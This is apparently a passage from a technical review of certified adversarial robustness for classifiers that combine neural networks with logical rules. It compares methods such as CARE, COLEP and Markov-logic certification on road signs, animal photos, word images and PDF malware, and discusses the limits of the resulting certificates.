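Yang and colleagues certify corrected answers, but the same bounds could certify rejection. Suppose a system rejects any picture whose penalty for breaking the rule "a cat is an animal" is above 0.3. If a false "cat" needs a score of at least 0.5, and no perturbation within the radius can raise "animal" above 0.3, the penalty is at least 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The system would then reject every picture within the radius that the attacker got misclassified as a cat.

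### Why many rules make the worst case hard to find

Their reasoning step is a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight. It makes every combination of true and false statements more likely the greater the total weight of the rules it satisfies, much as AGAIN does for concepts. Each model contributes its log-odds as a further weight. The probability of "stop sign" is then

Z₁ / Z₂,

where Z₁ adds up the exponentials of these total weights over all combinations in which "stop sign" is true, and Z₂ does so over all combinations. With 25 yes-or-no statements, there are about 34 million combinations to add up. There are also 34 million ways to set 25 models to their lower or upper bounds.

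Yang and colleagues prove that certifying such a system exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Their argument starts with a hypothetical fast test for whether a small change in a weight can move an answer's probability by more than a given amount. Someone with this test could add an adjustable bonus to the answer and search for the bonus at which its probability is most sensitive. The probability is most sensitive when it is exactly 50%, so they could work out from that bonus how likely the answer was without it. A fast test for robustness would therefore solve the counting problem too.

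They get around this by assuming that the developer can compute Z₁ and Z₂, which is realistic for small sets of rules, and by settling for a bound on the worst case. To bound the lowest possible probability, they minimise Z₁ and maximise Z₂ separately. That is easier, but it lets the attacker use one perturbation for Z₁ and a different one for Z₂. In the stop-sign example, this would give a useless lower bound of less than 0.001 instead of 0.766.

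To tighten the bound, the method adds a term λᵢεᵢ to the logarithm of each total, where εᵢ is the change in model i's output and λᵢ is a number the developer chooses. The terms cancel if the two perturbations are the same and can penalise the difference if they are not. Because every choice of λ gives a valid bound, the program can try many values at random or on a grid and keep the best without risking a false certificate, though a poor search can miss a valid one.

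### Certified road signs

Yang and colleagues tested this on the same 12 German road signs as KEMLP, with 13 extra detectors for features such as an octagonal border. One set of rules specifies which features each sign must have, and another specifies which features cannot appear together, such as two different shapes. The table gives certified accuracy at the best of three noise levels.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothed network alone | With detectors and rules | Gain in points |
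|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% | 0.8 |

The gain shrinks as the radius grows, possibly because the detectors' bounds loosen along with the main network's.

Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on a comparison at fixed noise. With σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.50, the network alone certified no pictures, while the full system certified 73.2%. The network alone probably failed because sampling caps the radius a single classifier can certify. The full system can exceed that cap by combining several bounds that would each be too weak alone. This would help an operator who had underestimated the attacker and chosen too little noise. But a developer who knows the radius in advance can add more noise, and then the rules gain only 2.3 points.

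The baseline also lacks the 13 detectors, so the gain could come from the rules, the extra networks or the extra labels. The gain is also small compared with the variation between baselines. In a later study by some of the same researchers, an ordinary smoothed network with the same architecture reached 78.6% at a radius of 0.50, more than the system with rules reached in this study, though on a different selection of test images.

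A second experiment used 4,810 news articles about nine companies. Language models extracted share prices and percentage changes, and the rules required the change to match the prices on consecutive days. When the attacker could move each model's output by up to 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 94.7% without rules to 100% with them. At 0.9, it rose from 38.4% to 58.8%. Yang and colleagues had no good way to certify language models against altered text, so they assumed these limits on the outputs. The result therefore certifies the reasoning step but does not establish how many words an attacker could change without affecting the answer.

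### Smoothing the whole system

A developer can avoid the worst-case calculation by treating the models and the rules as one large classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, add noise to the picture, run every model and the reasoning step on each noisy copy, and count the final answers. If p_A is the share of copies that get the most common answer and p_B the share that get the runner-up, no perturbation smaller than

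(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in the ℓ2 norm can change the result.

Because this proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the system, the reasoning step can be approximate. CARE replaces the Markov logic network with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information along the edges of a graph. Each edge joins two labels that appear in the same rule, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rules rather than exponentially. Training alternates between fitting the graph network's outputs to the weighted rules and adjusting the rules' weights, and it also uses the correct labels directly.

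Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four datasets. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 animals with 85 attributes, and its rules include "a raccoon is furry". Word50 contains pictures of 50 five-letter words, and its rules link each word to its letters. For example, d, a and m in the first, fourth and fifth places imply "dream". The third dataset contains the usual 12 road signs. The fourth contains harmless and malicious PDF files, each described by 3,514 yes-or-no features, and its radius is the number of features the attacker may change (an ℓ0 norm).

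| Dataset | Rules | Radius | Best rival | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 1,590 | 2.0 (ℓ2) | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Word50, whole words | 1,050 | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs | 58 | 0.4 (ℓ2) | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF files | 40 | 7 (ℓ0) | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The gains on animals and words are far larger than any certified gain on road signs, where CARE's lead over the best rival never exceeded 1.4 points, or about seven of the 486 test pictures.

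For the PDF files, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 22.6% to 54.5%, but the 22.6% comes from an ensemble of six networks trained without the extra labels. A single network trained with those labels and no rules reached 53.8%, so almost all of the reported gain at this radius seems to come from the labels. The rules may have contributed more at a radius of 5, where CARE scored 77.4% and the network with extra labels scored 72.7%.

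### Rules, extra models or extra labels?

On the animal photographs, CARE uses one main network and 113 others, one for each attribute and one for each of 28 broader groups such as "big cat". Zhang and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out which part helps.

Adding more networks of the same kind made little difference. Increasing an ensemble of animal classifiers from 3 to 30 raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 46.4% to 48.2%. Training one network on all the attributes didn't help much either. It scored 34.0% at a radius of 2.0, compared with 22.8% for the main network alone. CARE improved steadily as Zhang and colleagues added attribute and group networks and the rules about them. At the same radius, it scored 29.2% with 10, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all 113.

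To isolate the effect of the reasoning, they replaced the graph network with a linear classifier that received the same 163 outputs but no rules. At a radius of 2.0, the classifier reached at most 36.4%, compared with 61.8% for CARE, and they conclude that the reasoning is necessary.

The linear classifier is a weak baseline, though. With one kind of main network, it classified 52.2% of pictures correctly at a radius of zero, while that main network alone got 54.0%. A linear classifier could have matched the main network by using its scores and giving the other 113 models zero weight, so it was probably badly trained. One version's results are also identical to those of the network that learned all the attributes, at every radius and noise level, which suggests a copying error.

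Besides using rules, the graph network is larger than a linear classifier, is nonlinear, and was trained on the correct attributes as well as the correct animals. A fairer test would keep the graph network and its training but remove the rules or connect the labels at random. The results show that separate models for different attributes help much more than copies of one classifier, but without that test they don't show how much of the benefit depends on logic.

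CARE's attributes also resemble the bits of an error-correcting code. AwA2 assigns attributes by species, so every photograph of a fox has the same 85 values, and the attributes add no information about a picture beyond its species. They divide the 50 animals into groups in many different ways, and CARE can recover the animal from the predicted attributes even if some are wrong. Verma and Swami's code worked in much the same way, and its robustness collapsed under a better attack. A better attack can't lower CARE's certified figures, but they are correspondingly modest at large radii.

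The Word50 rules specify which words exist, which a picture of one letter can't show. Only 50 of the almost 12 million possible five-letter strings are on the list, and any three letters identify the word. This may be why Word50 shows the largest gain of the four.

### Comparing certificates with attacks

A system's true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy a developer can prove and its accuracy under the strongest known attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked CARE on Word50 in two ways. One attack followed the gradient of the main word network only. The other increased the errors of the word network and all the letter networks together. The table shows accuracy with σ = 0.5.

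| ℓ2 budget | Certified | Attack on all the networks | Attack on the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.0% | 60.4% | 72.6% |
| 1.2 | 16.2% | 46.2% | 63.2% |

(The first two columns of results use a main network trained to answer consistently under noise. Zhang and colleagues don't say which version the last column uses, so small differences from it mean little.)

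At a budget of 0.4, the certificate and the stronger attack put robust accuracy between 69.0% and 74.0%. At 1.2, the range widens to between 16.2% and 46.2%. The attack on all the networks could turn each letter into any wrong letter, without aiming for a particular false word, so the result would often be a string that isn't on the list, which the rules can correct. An attacker who chose another of the 50 words and pushed every network towards its letters would probably reduce accuracy further, but could not push it below the certified figure.

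### Certified sets of answers

*COLEP* (2024) certifies a set of possible answers, such as "stop or yield", instead of a single answer. It builds on conformal prediction, which chooses the set so that it contains the right answer at a stated rate, say 90% of the time. The developer scores how unusual the right answer looks on each held-out example and picks a cut-off that 90% of the scores pass. For a new picture, the set contains every answer whose score passes. The stated rate, called coverage, holds on average if new pictures resemble the held-out ones, but an attacker can break that condition.

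*COLEP* restores the guarantee for perturbations up to a size δ. It computes lower and upper bounds on each answer's probability, after applying the rules, over all such perturbations. It then enlarges the set to allow for the worst case. As a simplified example, suppose the cut-off is a probability of 0.4 and a possibly attacked picture gives "stop sign" 0.35. If the clean original could have given it as much as 0.6, "stop sign" stays in the set.

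The reasoning step uses probabilistic circuits, which arrange the sums and products of a probability calculation so that the computer can reuse intermediate results. The amount of computation depends on the size of the circuit rather than the number of true-or-false combinations, although complicated rules can require very large circuits.

Large sets make high coverage easy to achieve, since a set that names all 12 road signs always contains the correct one. A certified coverage figure should therefore be reported with the average set size. Coverage is also an average, so it does not guarantee that the set for a particular picture contains the correct sign.

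### Verification without added noise

Smoothing certifies a noisy average of a network. Formal verification tries to prove the same kind of statement about the original network by working through its calculations. This is hard even for ordinary networks, and adding rules makes it harder.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a neural network extracts symbols from an input and a symbolic component reasons about them with probabilities. It shows that exact verification is NP^#P-hard. Roughly, the verifier must search for the worst perturbation and solve a counting problem for each candidate, and the search would remain hard even if the counting took no time.

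Manginas and colleagues use relaxation, which replaces the exact set of outputs an attacker could reach with a larger set that is easier to describe. If every output in the larger set gives the right answer, so does every output the attacker can reach. If some don't, the check is inconclusive, because either the system is vulnerable or the approximation is too loose. They describe their method as the first of this kind for probabilistic systems with rules. It would suit an operator who can't accept the accuracy loss caused by the noise in smoothing, provided the bounds stay tight through both the network and the reasoning.

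### What the certificates leave out

The certified radii are small. An AwA2 image has 150,528 values, and an ℓ2 perturbation of 2.0 spread evenly over them changes each by about 1.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 12 to cover the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on images of this size. It would need about 1.7 on the much smaller road-sign images, while the largest radius in either study was 1.2.

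None of the road-sign certificates covers the stickers that KEMLP resisted, because turning even one pixel of a colour picture from black to white is an ℓ2 change of 1.73. They also don't cover a change of viewpoint or a fake sign. The PDF certificates are similarly narrow. CARE's certified accuracy falls from 54.5% to 13.5% when the attacker may change eight features instead of seven.

A certificate also shows only that an answer won't change, not that it is correct. The rule that raccoons are grey fails for an albino raccoon, so a system that relies heavily on this rule could misclassify the animal and still have a valid certificate. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it reflects such mistakes in the test pictures, but it doesn't cover other pictures, where false rules can also make the system reliably wrong.

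Certification also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each animal photograph, so certifying one picture with 114 networks takes more than a million network evaluations. Yang and colleagues report that certifying a road sign with 25 models takes 5.39 seconds, during which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 145 metres. Developers can compute certificates for test pictures in advance, and a prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies, but a smoothed system on the road still has to run every model many times for each picture.
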